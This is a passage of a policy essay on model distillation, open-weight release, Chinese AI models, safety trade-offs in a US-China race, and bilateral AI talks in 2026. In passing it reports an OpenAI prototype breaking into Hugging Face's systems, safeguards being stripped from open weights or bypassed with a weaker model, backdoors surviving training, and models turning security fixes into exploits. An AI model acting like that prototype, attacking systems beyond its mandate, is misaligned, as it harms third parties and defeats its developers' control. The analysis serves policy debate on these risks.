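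The example leaves out the cost of research, which Thompson expects growing sales to cover. Suppose a fourth company distills the leader's model and can also supply 10 units at $15. If buyers want no more than 30 units at that price, the third supplier drops out, the price falls to about $15, and the leader's profit is halved to $50. If research cost $70, the leader could pay for it before the newcomer arrived but not afterwards. This may not happen, because lower prices may bring in many more buyers. Computing power is also so scarce at the moment that a newcomer would struggle to add capacity, so the risk to research incentives would grow as chips became easier to get.

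American companies kept releasing better models throughout 2026 despite the covert distillation that Anthropic had been counting since February, which is some evidence against the gloomier view. Sokhansanj adds that frontier developers have themselves benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data, and that giving them broad rights over what others learn from their models would concentrate AI in a few companies. That is a good argument against creating new property rights in model outputs, but a less persuasive one for overriding a contract, since a company that cannot forbid distillation may sell its best model only inside finished products or delay releasing it. Start-ups that build on these models would then lose access they have today.

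### Dangerous abilities

A distilled model often refuses less than its teacher, and users can remove the remaining refusals once the weights are published. Thompson's law would therefore probably produce more capable models without dependable safeguards. Providers could still block a distiller's questions about weapons or exploits, as Fable's safeguards did when Zhipu tried to copy its hacking abilities. That should limit direct copying of dangerous skills.

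It would work less well for hacking than for biology, because hacking depends more on general programming skill. Thompson accepts that cybersecurity is the one good reason to fear powerful Chinese models, but the proposal doesn't require distilled models to pass a test before publication. Congress could easily add that requirement.

### Licensed distillation

Despite its interest in the outcome, Sequoia asks for less than Thompson does. It proposes that frontier companies sell training rights to verified Western and allied developers, who could then publish their models or keep them private. The provider would charge for, measure and audit access. Access could cover only certain abilities and lag behind the newest model, and the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities could be excluded. If no voluntary market appeared, the government could make such licences a condition of large federal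 AI contracts.

Licensed distillation could begin without a new law, since providers can already give permission and the Huizenga bill exempts training that the model's owner has authorised. Licensing also solves some of the problems with a general right to distill. The provider knows who the customer is, recovers part of its research costs, and can require the customer to add safety training and to test copies with that training removed before release.

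The delay is the hardest licence term to set. A student model that learns from a three-month-old teacher and takes two months to train will be about five months behind the frontier at release. On Raschka's index, Chinese flagships have recently been two to three months behind at launch, so an American developer would do better to use Kimi, which is free. In CAISI's tests, Chinese models were six to eight months behind, and by that measure the licence would be worth buying. If the delay is long enough to protect a provider's sales, few developers might buy the licence.

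A licence also cannot control what happens to an open model after publication. Foreign developers could learn from it as they could under Thompson's law, though later and without the subjects the licence excluded. Licences for private use would avoid this, but they would not help volunteers, universities and others who depend on published weights. For open release, the best use of a licence may be to transfer ordinary coding, mathematics and office skills, where Chinese open models are already strong and an American equivalent would add little danger.

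Sokhansanj proposes instead to leave the contracts that ban distillation alone and act against fraud, by letting companies share evidence of false accounts and helping them bring hacking cases. As a response to covert distillation, this fits the evidence best. But it would not change the position of American open developers. Their contracts would still ban them from distilling closed American models, though providers seldom enforce the ban, and they could still lawfully distill Chinese ones.

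### Learning from Chinese models

That supply is already a partial answer to the complaint of unfairness. If Moonshot trained on Claude, American developers can train on Kimi and get back some of what Anthropic lost, along with whatever Moonshot's researchers added.

Chinese models could carry hidden faults. Sequoia does not allege that Qwen or Kimi contains a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, but it notes that nobody can rule one out by inspecting the weights. Researchers have shown that implanted behaviour can survive further training. Training on a Chinese model's outputs is probably safer than running the model itself, since the developer can read and filter them, but in distillation experiments, data that looked clean has passed on unsafe preferences. That risk is a strong reason to want an American teacher model for defence or critical infrastructure.

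The supply of new Chinese open models could also stop. In October China's commerce ministry proposed requiring licences to export the weights of the country's most advanced models, though not weights already public, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Western developers would keep every model they had downloaded, but the models they distil from would become outdated. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were the last release, it would be about nine months behind the closed frontier by June 2027, and a licence to distil a three-month-old American model would then be far more valuable than it is today. American sanctions that made Chinese models legally risky to use would have much the same effect, even if Beijing imposed no restrictions.

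## Does the argument justify open release?

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, three senior members of the Trump administration debated for weeks whether to impose sanctions or trade bans on Chinese open-weight models. They were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Silicon Valley objected and the administration backed off for the time being, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source*. In a letter, the technology companies defended open weights in general, partly on the ground that attackers will use advanced AI anyway. The letter is the most prominent attempt to get from step 2 of the argument to open release.

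### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

The officials had several tools. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the administration had considered an executive order in 2025 that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points to a Commerce Department programme for foreign technology. The department used it in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected vehicles.

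The case for such measures mostly concerns risks to American users, not help to attackers. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on topics sensitive to Beijing. Running the model on American hardware keeps data out of China but does not fix this problem.

A ban would also be expensive. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by two House committees, which found that 60% of the tokens Americans sent through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren thought the committees were vague about specific dangers. DoorDash, one of the companies they questioned, said it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is sensible with any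 model.

By mid-October there was no general ban, and Congress was focusing on government use. Zhou describes a House bill that would forbid federal agencies to use Chinese models or software built on them. A Senate provision for the defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from at least ten Chinese developers, or "derivative" models that others had substantially distilled from them. That definition could cover some American open models, if Nathan Lambert is right that Nvidia's latest ones are largely distilled from Chinese models.

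In November, Chinese developers still feared a wider ban. According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory thought US lawmakers might make it illegal to download and run the models. Such a law would be a clear example of step 1, since it would stop American start-ups from using the models but leave criminals and foreign governments with the same files as before.

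### The industry letter

The open letter that Microsoft posted, dated 24 July, argues that open weights create competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let small firms and universities build on advanced models. The signatories also argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that developers of closed models can suffer breaches or failures that outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few such models creates "single points of failure". They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They want the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

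Events in 2026 support the argument about single points of failure. One letter from the Commerce Department made Fable unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks, and safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigators during an attack. But Hugging Face got around the block by using GLM-5.2, a model about seven months behind the frontier. This is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, but only weak evidence that developers should publish their best models.

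The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, in which many people can look for flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in his newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* that the comparison mostly fails. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send a correction to everyone. Nobody can find a dangerous tendency by reading billions of weights, and a developer cannot push a repaired version to people who prefer the old one. Researchers do learn a great deal by experimenting on open weights, but Mowshowitz relays Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that developers could give them that kind of access without putting the weights online.

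### Who signed

Counts of the signatories differ because the list kept growing. Microsoft and 24 other organisations signed the first version. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies on 2 August, and a later August version has about 270. Some articles give a figure of 179, which comes from a separate letter of 22 July signed by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. The Atlantic Council notes that this second letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products.

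OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret. Just before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models even though it had signed.

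OpenAI signed the letter while seeking limits on Chinese models. These positions are not strictly contradictory. An OpenAI spokesperson said that China's progress was not an argument against openness but showed the need for a national framework. But the threat of restrictions on Chinese models prompted the letter, so Congress can learn little from OpenAI's signature about what the company would accept.

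Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Forlini points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open models, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other people's models, want cheaper models. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from a ban, as Amodei acknowledged.

### Amodei's reply

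Amodei published his answer on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, a danger that publishing weights does not affect. His lesser fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend.

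Amodei would address the first fear with chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation. He wants to address the second with mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He expects the tests to show whether openness adds risk and whether developers can reduce that risk.

Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it was at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Even in the best case, defence would take years, as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

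Some critics thought the reply evasive. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander notes that Amodei endorsed only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes his proposals as an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open competitors. That goes beyond what he wrote, since he explicitly rejected a blanket ban. But sanctions on a Chinese developer for distillation could still make its models too risky for American companies to use, so in practice they may be closer to a ban than he suggests.

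### What follows if the state already has it

If a hostile state has an ability equal to that of a closed American model, publishing the model doesn't increase that state's ability. Whether publication helps other attackers depends on how the state got its substitute.

If the state downloaded a foreign open-weight model, opportunistic attackers can download it too, so the American release adds little to their abilities either. If the state stole weights, used false accounts or trained a model in secret, opportunistic attackers gained nothing from its success, and the American release would give them their first access to such a model. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 and the Russian-linked group in its September 2026 report both used Claude through accounts, which gave nobody else access to it. False accounts are the best-documented way around the rules, but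 evidence that states use them is not a reason to publish a model.

People can also accept that restriction is futile and still choose something other than open release. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that U.S. export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. They conclude that the United States should regulate AI better at home, as China and European countries do.

### A hacking ability that rivals already match

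GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, cheaply turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that is equally good at turning security fixes into attacks and no better at any other dangerous task.

A state gains nothing from the release. Opportunists gain little, because they already have the Chinese model, which probably does what they ask. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Defenders also gain little raw ability, but some are barred from using Chinese models, as defence contractors would be under the proposed rules. An American equivalent could make a real difference to them, so the case for release is good.

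The argument depends on whether the models already available are equally capable. In July, an article in The American Conservative suggested that a Chinese model from June might match Mythos in cybersecurity. The description fits GLM-5.2, which AISI judged to be about level with Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos. Even the newer Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at building exploits. If an American company had published a Mythos-class model in July because it believed China already had one, it would have given every attacker an ability that no open model then offered.

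Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, and it could build complete working attacks. A company that had waited those few weeks would have found the gap much smaller and the case for release stronger. Delay leaves defenders without the model, but the company can end a delay whenever it likes, while it can never withdraw the weights after release. This favours testing first when nobody is sure whether a rival has caught up.

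### A biological ability that they do not match

Suppose a closed American model could guide someone with little training through making a pandemic virus, and no open model could. Nobody has publicly shown that a current model can do this. In 2025 OpenAI judged that gpt-oss would not give novices meaningful help with known threats, even if someone retrained it for misuse.

In a 2025 laboratory study, language models did not help novices much, which suggests that practical barriers remain. But an analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which makes the study less reassuring. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) adds that scientists have already used AI to design entirely new viruses, though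 only ones that infect bacteria.

The table compares what a release would add in the two cases.

| Who gains | Hacking ability that a foreign open model already has | Biological ability that no open model has |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | nothing new | little for a state with a strong weapons programme, possibly a lot for a moderately funded one |
| Opportunistic attackers | little new | the ability itself, for the first time |
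| Defenders | an American model for those who cannot use Chinese ones | help with research, but not with most of the work of protecting people |

The argument fails here even if a rival state secretly has the same ability. Most governments have reason to hesitate before starting a pandemic that would reach their own citizens, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate against AI-made biological weapons for that reason. A small group that wants mass death has no such reason to hesitate, and a release would help such a group most.

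Defenders cannot stop a virus just by downloading the model the attacker used. A software maker can write a fix in hours and send it to users over the internet, though many users install it late. To stop a new virus, people have to detect the outbreak, develop a vaccine, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and deliver it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes separate chapters to detection, attribution, response and resilience, and uses COVID-19 to diagnose failures in existing monitoring systems. AI can speed up some of this work, but vaccine researchers could get that help through vetted access to a closed model, without open release.

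Restriction hinders research in biology too, since cautious filters already refuse some routine questions from legitimate researchers. That is a reason to improve the filters and approve more biologists for access.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

Scott Alexander thinks open weights probably cannot last in the long run, but he would leave them alone for now. He argues that governments rarely act before a disaster but react strongly after one. Hacking with open models might cause billions of dollars in damage, and the government would then step in long before the internet collapsed.

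He applies the same reasoning to biology. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so a small attack should come first and cause a panic.

Alexander acknowledges that this argument could fail because bioterrorism is so rare that a warning attack might not occur in time. As a rough calculation, if the help that AI gives attackers doubled every four months, it would take about nine doublings, or three years, to go from making them twice as effective to making them a thousand times as effective. If would-be attackers made an attempt using AI about once a year on average, the chance of no attempt in those three years would be about 5%. If they made one every five years, it would be about 55%. These rates are only illustrations, and Alexander expects better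 tools to produce more attempts as well as deadlier ones.

A ban after the first attack would also not recall models already public or stop foreign developers from publishing more. By then the best public model might be much more capable than the one the attacker used. Waiting for an attack before banning open release therefore seems a reasonable risk for hacking, where people can repair most of the damage, but a poor one for pandemics.

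### One foreign release and the public floor

Supporters of open release sometimes argue that restraint by American developers became pointless once a Chinese company published a strong model. Alexander summarises the idea as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Restraint does lose its purpose for abilities the foreign model already has, but it still matters for abilities that model lacks.

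In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. Its release therefore raised the public floor, the level of capability available to everyone. Publishing the best closed American model in July would have raised the floor by another 11.5 steps. Steps in a simulation do not translate directly into real break-ins, but the remaining gap shows that a foreign release removes only part of the reason for restraint.

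Each release also becomes the baseline for judging the next, as Bengio and colleagues warned. If every developer publishes only models at most 10% more capable than the best public one, each can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet eight such releases can more than double the capability available to attackers. Someone has to compare each release with a fixed level of danger as well as with the previous release.

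American restraint mostly gains time. If open foreign models keep improving, holding back an American model with strong hacking skills delays public access to those skills by roughly the gap that AISI measured, four to seven months. Defenders can use that time to repair software, if they have access to the model. The same delay would help far less in biology, because a few months is not enough to build defences against a pandemic. There the aim has to be keeping dangerous abilities out of openly available models for as long as possible, which requires Chinese developers to hold back as well.

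### Release in tiers

Several proposals try to keep most of the benefits of openness without publishing everything. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would base each model's degree of openness on its safety test results. Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not expose the weights. The most capable models might not be safe at any of these levels of access.

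The middle tier is the weak point because every approved download puts a complete copy of the model on somebody else's computer, and one leak makes the model public permanently. Mowshowitz cites Meta's first Llama model, which leaked after Meta sent researchers download links. Sandboxes avoid that problem, so a model that is too dangerous to publish probably belongs in one.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting closed developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security and against distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper acknowledges that the range of models strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow. The proposal fits the hacking case above well, since a scheduled release could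 wait until foreign open models had caught up.

Gomes makes a different objection, that restriction moves risky use out of sight. When people cannot get a model openly, they turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Such figures show that people evade rules, but not that hidden use does more harm than a general release would.

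Gomes's argument is stronger for countries outside the rivalry. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs, so elsewhere a downloaded model may be the only realistic way for a government to run AI under its own control. Gomes proposes building checks into chips to verify what they are running and creating an international body similar to the IAEA's nuclear inspectorate, rather than having developers publish everything. Existing chips lack these checks, so the proposal could not govern the models of 2026.

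### Mandatory testing

Amodei and some of his critics agree that models should be tested. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, American or Chinese, should pass assessments for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before anyone may offer it on the American market. China already screens models before public release, though mainly for political content. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes starting with published tests and voluntary standards, then using the results to justify restrictions on particular developers. It estimates that $60 million a year would let CAISI test Chinese models regularly.

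Mowshowitz doubts that testing can make a frontier open model safe, because anyone can remove its protections afterwards. He thinks the only ways left to deal with dangerous hacking abilities in open models are to repair enough software in time or accept the damage. His conclusion is too strong for models below a danger threshold, and he allows that people can reasonably support openness up to some level. Above that level, testing can still show the developer that a model should not be published. For that purpose, testers have to examine copies with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

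A US testing rule would bind American developers far more than Chinese ones. Barring Kimi from the American market would protect American customers from its faults but, as Amodei said of a ban, would not keep the weights from an attacker. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective.

No such rule existed in the summer of 2026. In August the administration announced that it had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models, but it did not disclose the contents (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. A House bill has a similar gap. It would require large providers to be able to switch a model off, but Mowshowitz points out that it exempts open-weight models in practice because nobody can switch them off.

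## If rivals ignore the rules, what are the rules still for?

Some opponents of restriction argue that access rules cannot stop a determined state, and also that safety rules of any kind are pointless, or even self-defeating, while a rival ignores them. President Trump came close to this position when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and intended to keep its lead over China.

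That conclusion would follow if every safety rule existed to keep a capability away from China, but many rules have other purposes.

### What the rules are for

| Purpose | Example | Effect if a rival state ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse by others | refusing requests, checking customers | the rule fails against that state but still hinders people with no other model |
| Preventing accidents and loss of control at home | isolating a model during a hacking test | none |
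| Making systems reliable | error limits for a model that helps to run a power grid | none |
| Influencing rivals | agreed limits, shared safety methods | the rule fails unless the rival also sees a benefit |

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows why the second purpose matters. Better isolation would have prevented it, whatever Chinese laboratories were doing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who usually stresses competition with China, blamed OpenAI's management for the incident. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he says the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to."

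The Trump administration has also accepted some rules of this kind. In December, six American companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce a timetable for technical controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). If the companies keep these promises, they will lower the risk of another such accident even if no Chinese company does the same.

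One safety measure can serve several purposes. Testing a model's hacking ability helps its developer decide both who may use the model and how carefully to isolate it. If a government dropped such tests because China could get the capability anyway, developers would also know less about how much isolation their models need.

### A race with invented numbers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are competing to build the most capable model. The numbers in this example are invented. With its current safety effort, A has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident this year. B is less careful and has a 10% chance. A has a 60% chance of being ahead at the end of the year.

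If A cuts its safety effort, it works faster and its chance of being ahead rises to 70%, but its chance of an accident rises from 2% to 6%. B's chance of an accident is still 10%, so the chance of at least one accident rises from 11.8% (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) to 15.4% (1 − 0.94 × 0.90).

Suppose A loses 100 units if either developer has an accident and X units if A is behind at the end of the year. The cut adds 3.6 units to A's expected accident losses and reduces its expected loss from being behind by 0.10X, so A benefits only if X is greater than 36. If the cut raised A's chance of being ahead by only two percentage points, X would have to be greater than 180, so A would have to regard falling behind as much worse than a serious accident.

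B can cut its safety effort too. The next table assumes that this raises B's chance of an accident to 15% and gives it the same ten-point gain in the race. It also assumes that being behind means a loss of 50 units.

| Who cuts safety effort | Chance of at least one accident | Chance that A is ahead | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.8% | 60% | 31.8 |
| Only A | 15.4% | 70% | 30.4 |
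| Only B | 16.7% | 50% | 41.7 |
| Both | 20.1% | 60% | 40.1 |

Whatever B does, A does slightly better by cutting. The same is true of B, though by a very small margin. But if both cut, neither gains ground and the chance of an accident nearly doubles. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives each side a reason to want an agreement that binds the other. It may explain why Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants the United States to stay ahead of China, called in September for a global slowdown rather than an American one. Sputnik reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

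### The danger of falling behind

The best argument for relaxing the rules is that a less careful rival becomes more dangerous when it leads. The leader has the most capable systems, so its mistakes can do the most damage, and nobody else has a stronger model to contain them. An authoritarian leader might also use its advantage to coerce other countries. In November, Bessent made the related argument that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

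Suppose in this example that B's chance of an accident is 10% when it is behind but higher when it is ahead. If A cuts its own safety effort, B is less likely to lead, but A is more likely to have an accident. The total risk of an accident falls only if B's chance of one when it leads is more than about 43%. Someone who cares only about preventing accidents can therefore consistently support cutting American safety effort if they think a Chinese lead would probably end in disaster, but not if they think it would be only somewhat more dangerous. In the second case, they would also have to fear what China would do with the lead.

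The argument also assumes that relaxing the rules would change who leads. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If so, it could spend a month on a safety test and keep its lead. Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are shorter, from about two months to eight, and at the lower end a month matters much more. But the people who most want to relax the rules often claim the largest lead, which weakens their case.

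Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reply that lower standards damage the country that adopts them. They define a risk threshold as the level of risk above which somebody must act. If the military loosens its thresholds to adopt AI faster, it will use less reliable systems in its operations, and these may cause tactical and strategic mistakes. Adversaries can also exploit the security flaws in those systems. Military safety standards influence civilian ones, so the damage could spread to infrastructure that the public uses.

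Khlaaf and Myers West draw on the nuclear arms race, which people often cite as a precedent for hurrying. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed the first formal methods of risk analysis while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and others should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both.

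Their paper dates from April 2025, and its remarks about AI's "persistent lack of performance" are now badly out of date. It does not measure how often any military system fails. They also treat catastrophic risks from AI as speculative, so they would reject much of what worries Amodei. But the point about reliability still applies to more capable models, because commanders will rely more heavily on them and their rare failures may then do more harm.

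The reply is also a stronger argument against cutting some safety measures than others. A long government preview before release takes time and may add little to a model's reliability, so a country in a close race has good reason to shorten it. The same country would gain much less from testing models without isolation, or from installing a model in a power grid before anyone knows how often it fails.

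### Sharing alignment methods

A country can also try to make its rival safer. The online essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that governments publish their alignment methods, which keep a model doing what its developers intend, but keep secret the methods that make it more capable. If American researchers found a better way to detect deceptive answers, China could use it too. The United States would keep most of its lead, and the risk of anyone losing control of a model would fall.

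In the invented race, suppose A publishes its methods and B uses them to lower its chance of an accident from 10% to 7%. The chance of at least one accident falls from 11.8% to 8.9%. A could not achieve this alone, because B's 10% would remain even if A eliminated its own risk. One side may reduce the danger more by helping a more careless rival than by taking extra care itself.

One objection is that alignment and capability overlap. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it both more obedient and more useful. The essay accepts this but treats the overlap as a matter of degree. Tools for inspecting a model, evaluation tests and monitoring systems add little capability, so developers could publish them in full. For methods that improve both, developers could leave out the details that matter most for capability, though they would sometimes have to accept a small loss. That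 concession contradicts the essay's claim that publication "costs nothing strategically", but the proposal only requires the loss to be small.

A harder problem is that alignment makes a model follow its owner's wishes, including those of an authoritarian government. The essay warns that AI could free dictators from their dependence on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, yet a well-aligned model would carry out those orders. Sharing alignment methods reduces accidents but may increase deliberate abuse. The rival must also choose to use them, and the main reason to expect that it would is its own interest in avoiding accidents. The essay predicts that state agencies will not publish their methods voluntarily, and calls for legislatures to require publication and international inspectors to check.

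### Open models and people who take no precautions

The same interest in avoiding accidents may not restrain users of open-weight models. A government or large laboratory that runs a powerful model has something to lose and has the resources to take some precautions. Once a developer publishes the weights, thousands of people can run the model, and some will take no precautions.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that most of the defences Amodei recommends assume a closed model. Even perfect control of Claude by Anthropic would do nothing about an autonomous agent that somebody else built on an open model and left running unattended. The essay describes open models as an important public good and does not call for a ban on them.

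The essay quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast. Kokotajlo thought that in 2028 a small laboratory might publish an open model equivalent to a closed one from February 2027. By then, he thought, governments and companies would be using far stronger closed systems, which would probably find and stop anyone who tried to build a bioweapon with the open model. The essay objects that this would require surveillance of open-model users around the world, which few AI leaders support and no country could impose alone.

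Kokotajlo's argument depends on a large gap between closed and open models. That gap is now only months, and neither side has the "army of superintelligences" he describes. But most people can use the largest open models only through hosting companies, which can watch for agents behaving strangely. That protection weakens as smaller models improve.

The number of operators also matters. If 1,000 organisations each ran a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident that year would be about 63%. These figures are invented too, but they show why a state's possession of a model is a poor reason to publish it. The state might lose control of the model, and publication would add a separate risk from every careless operator.

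### Does China ignore safety?

The argument depends on a rival ignoring the rules, but much of the evidence for that, such as covert distillation, concerns American access rules. These rules exist largely to keep China behind, so a Chinese company that breaks them may still try to prevent its own models from causing harm. American companies would probably look for ways around a Chinese rule that kept them behind.

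China has its own rules. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The review deals mainly with political content, and the measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Neither these measures nor the American preview before release would cover an accident like the one at OpenAI, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

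Government tests of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 are good evidence that Chinese developers do less to prevent misuse by strangers. Outsiders know much less about how carefully Chinese laboratories isolate and monitor their own models, which matters more for preventing loss of control.

Beijing is also reconsidering how open its companies should be. The Wire China quotes Xi as urging an audience in Shanghai on 17 July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the way AI was advancing.

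Ten days earlier, Reuters had reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that they discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting Chinese ones. According to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, the commerce ministry had held meetings for a month, and the limits could also cover unreleased models. The ministry then proposed export licences in October.

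Such limits would keep Chinese technology from foreigners but not make a model safer inside China. They might still reduce misuse elsewhere, because criminals and careless users could no longer download the newest Chinese models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the newspaper that China would "have to face up to the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous". He thought Beijing was now in the position Washington had been in a few months earlier, when it restricted Mythos.

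### The talks from September to November

Washington and Beijing also began to discuss shared dangers. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, and they agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line" for AI emergencies. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, and suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

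Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest, official form of sharing safety methods.

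The presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments have not said which actions count as major, or whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

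The Chinese account was more cautious. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

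On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of what his administration calls super intelligence. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Still, two months earlier he had refused to slow down.

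The incident line is probably the most useful result so far, if the two governments use it. For the first few days after the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody outside OpenAI knew who was responsible. If the same models had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the American government. A quick call could prevent an accident from becoming a military crisis, and it would help both sides even if Chinese companies kept distilling Claude. The talks also continued even though Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

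### The Paris Call

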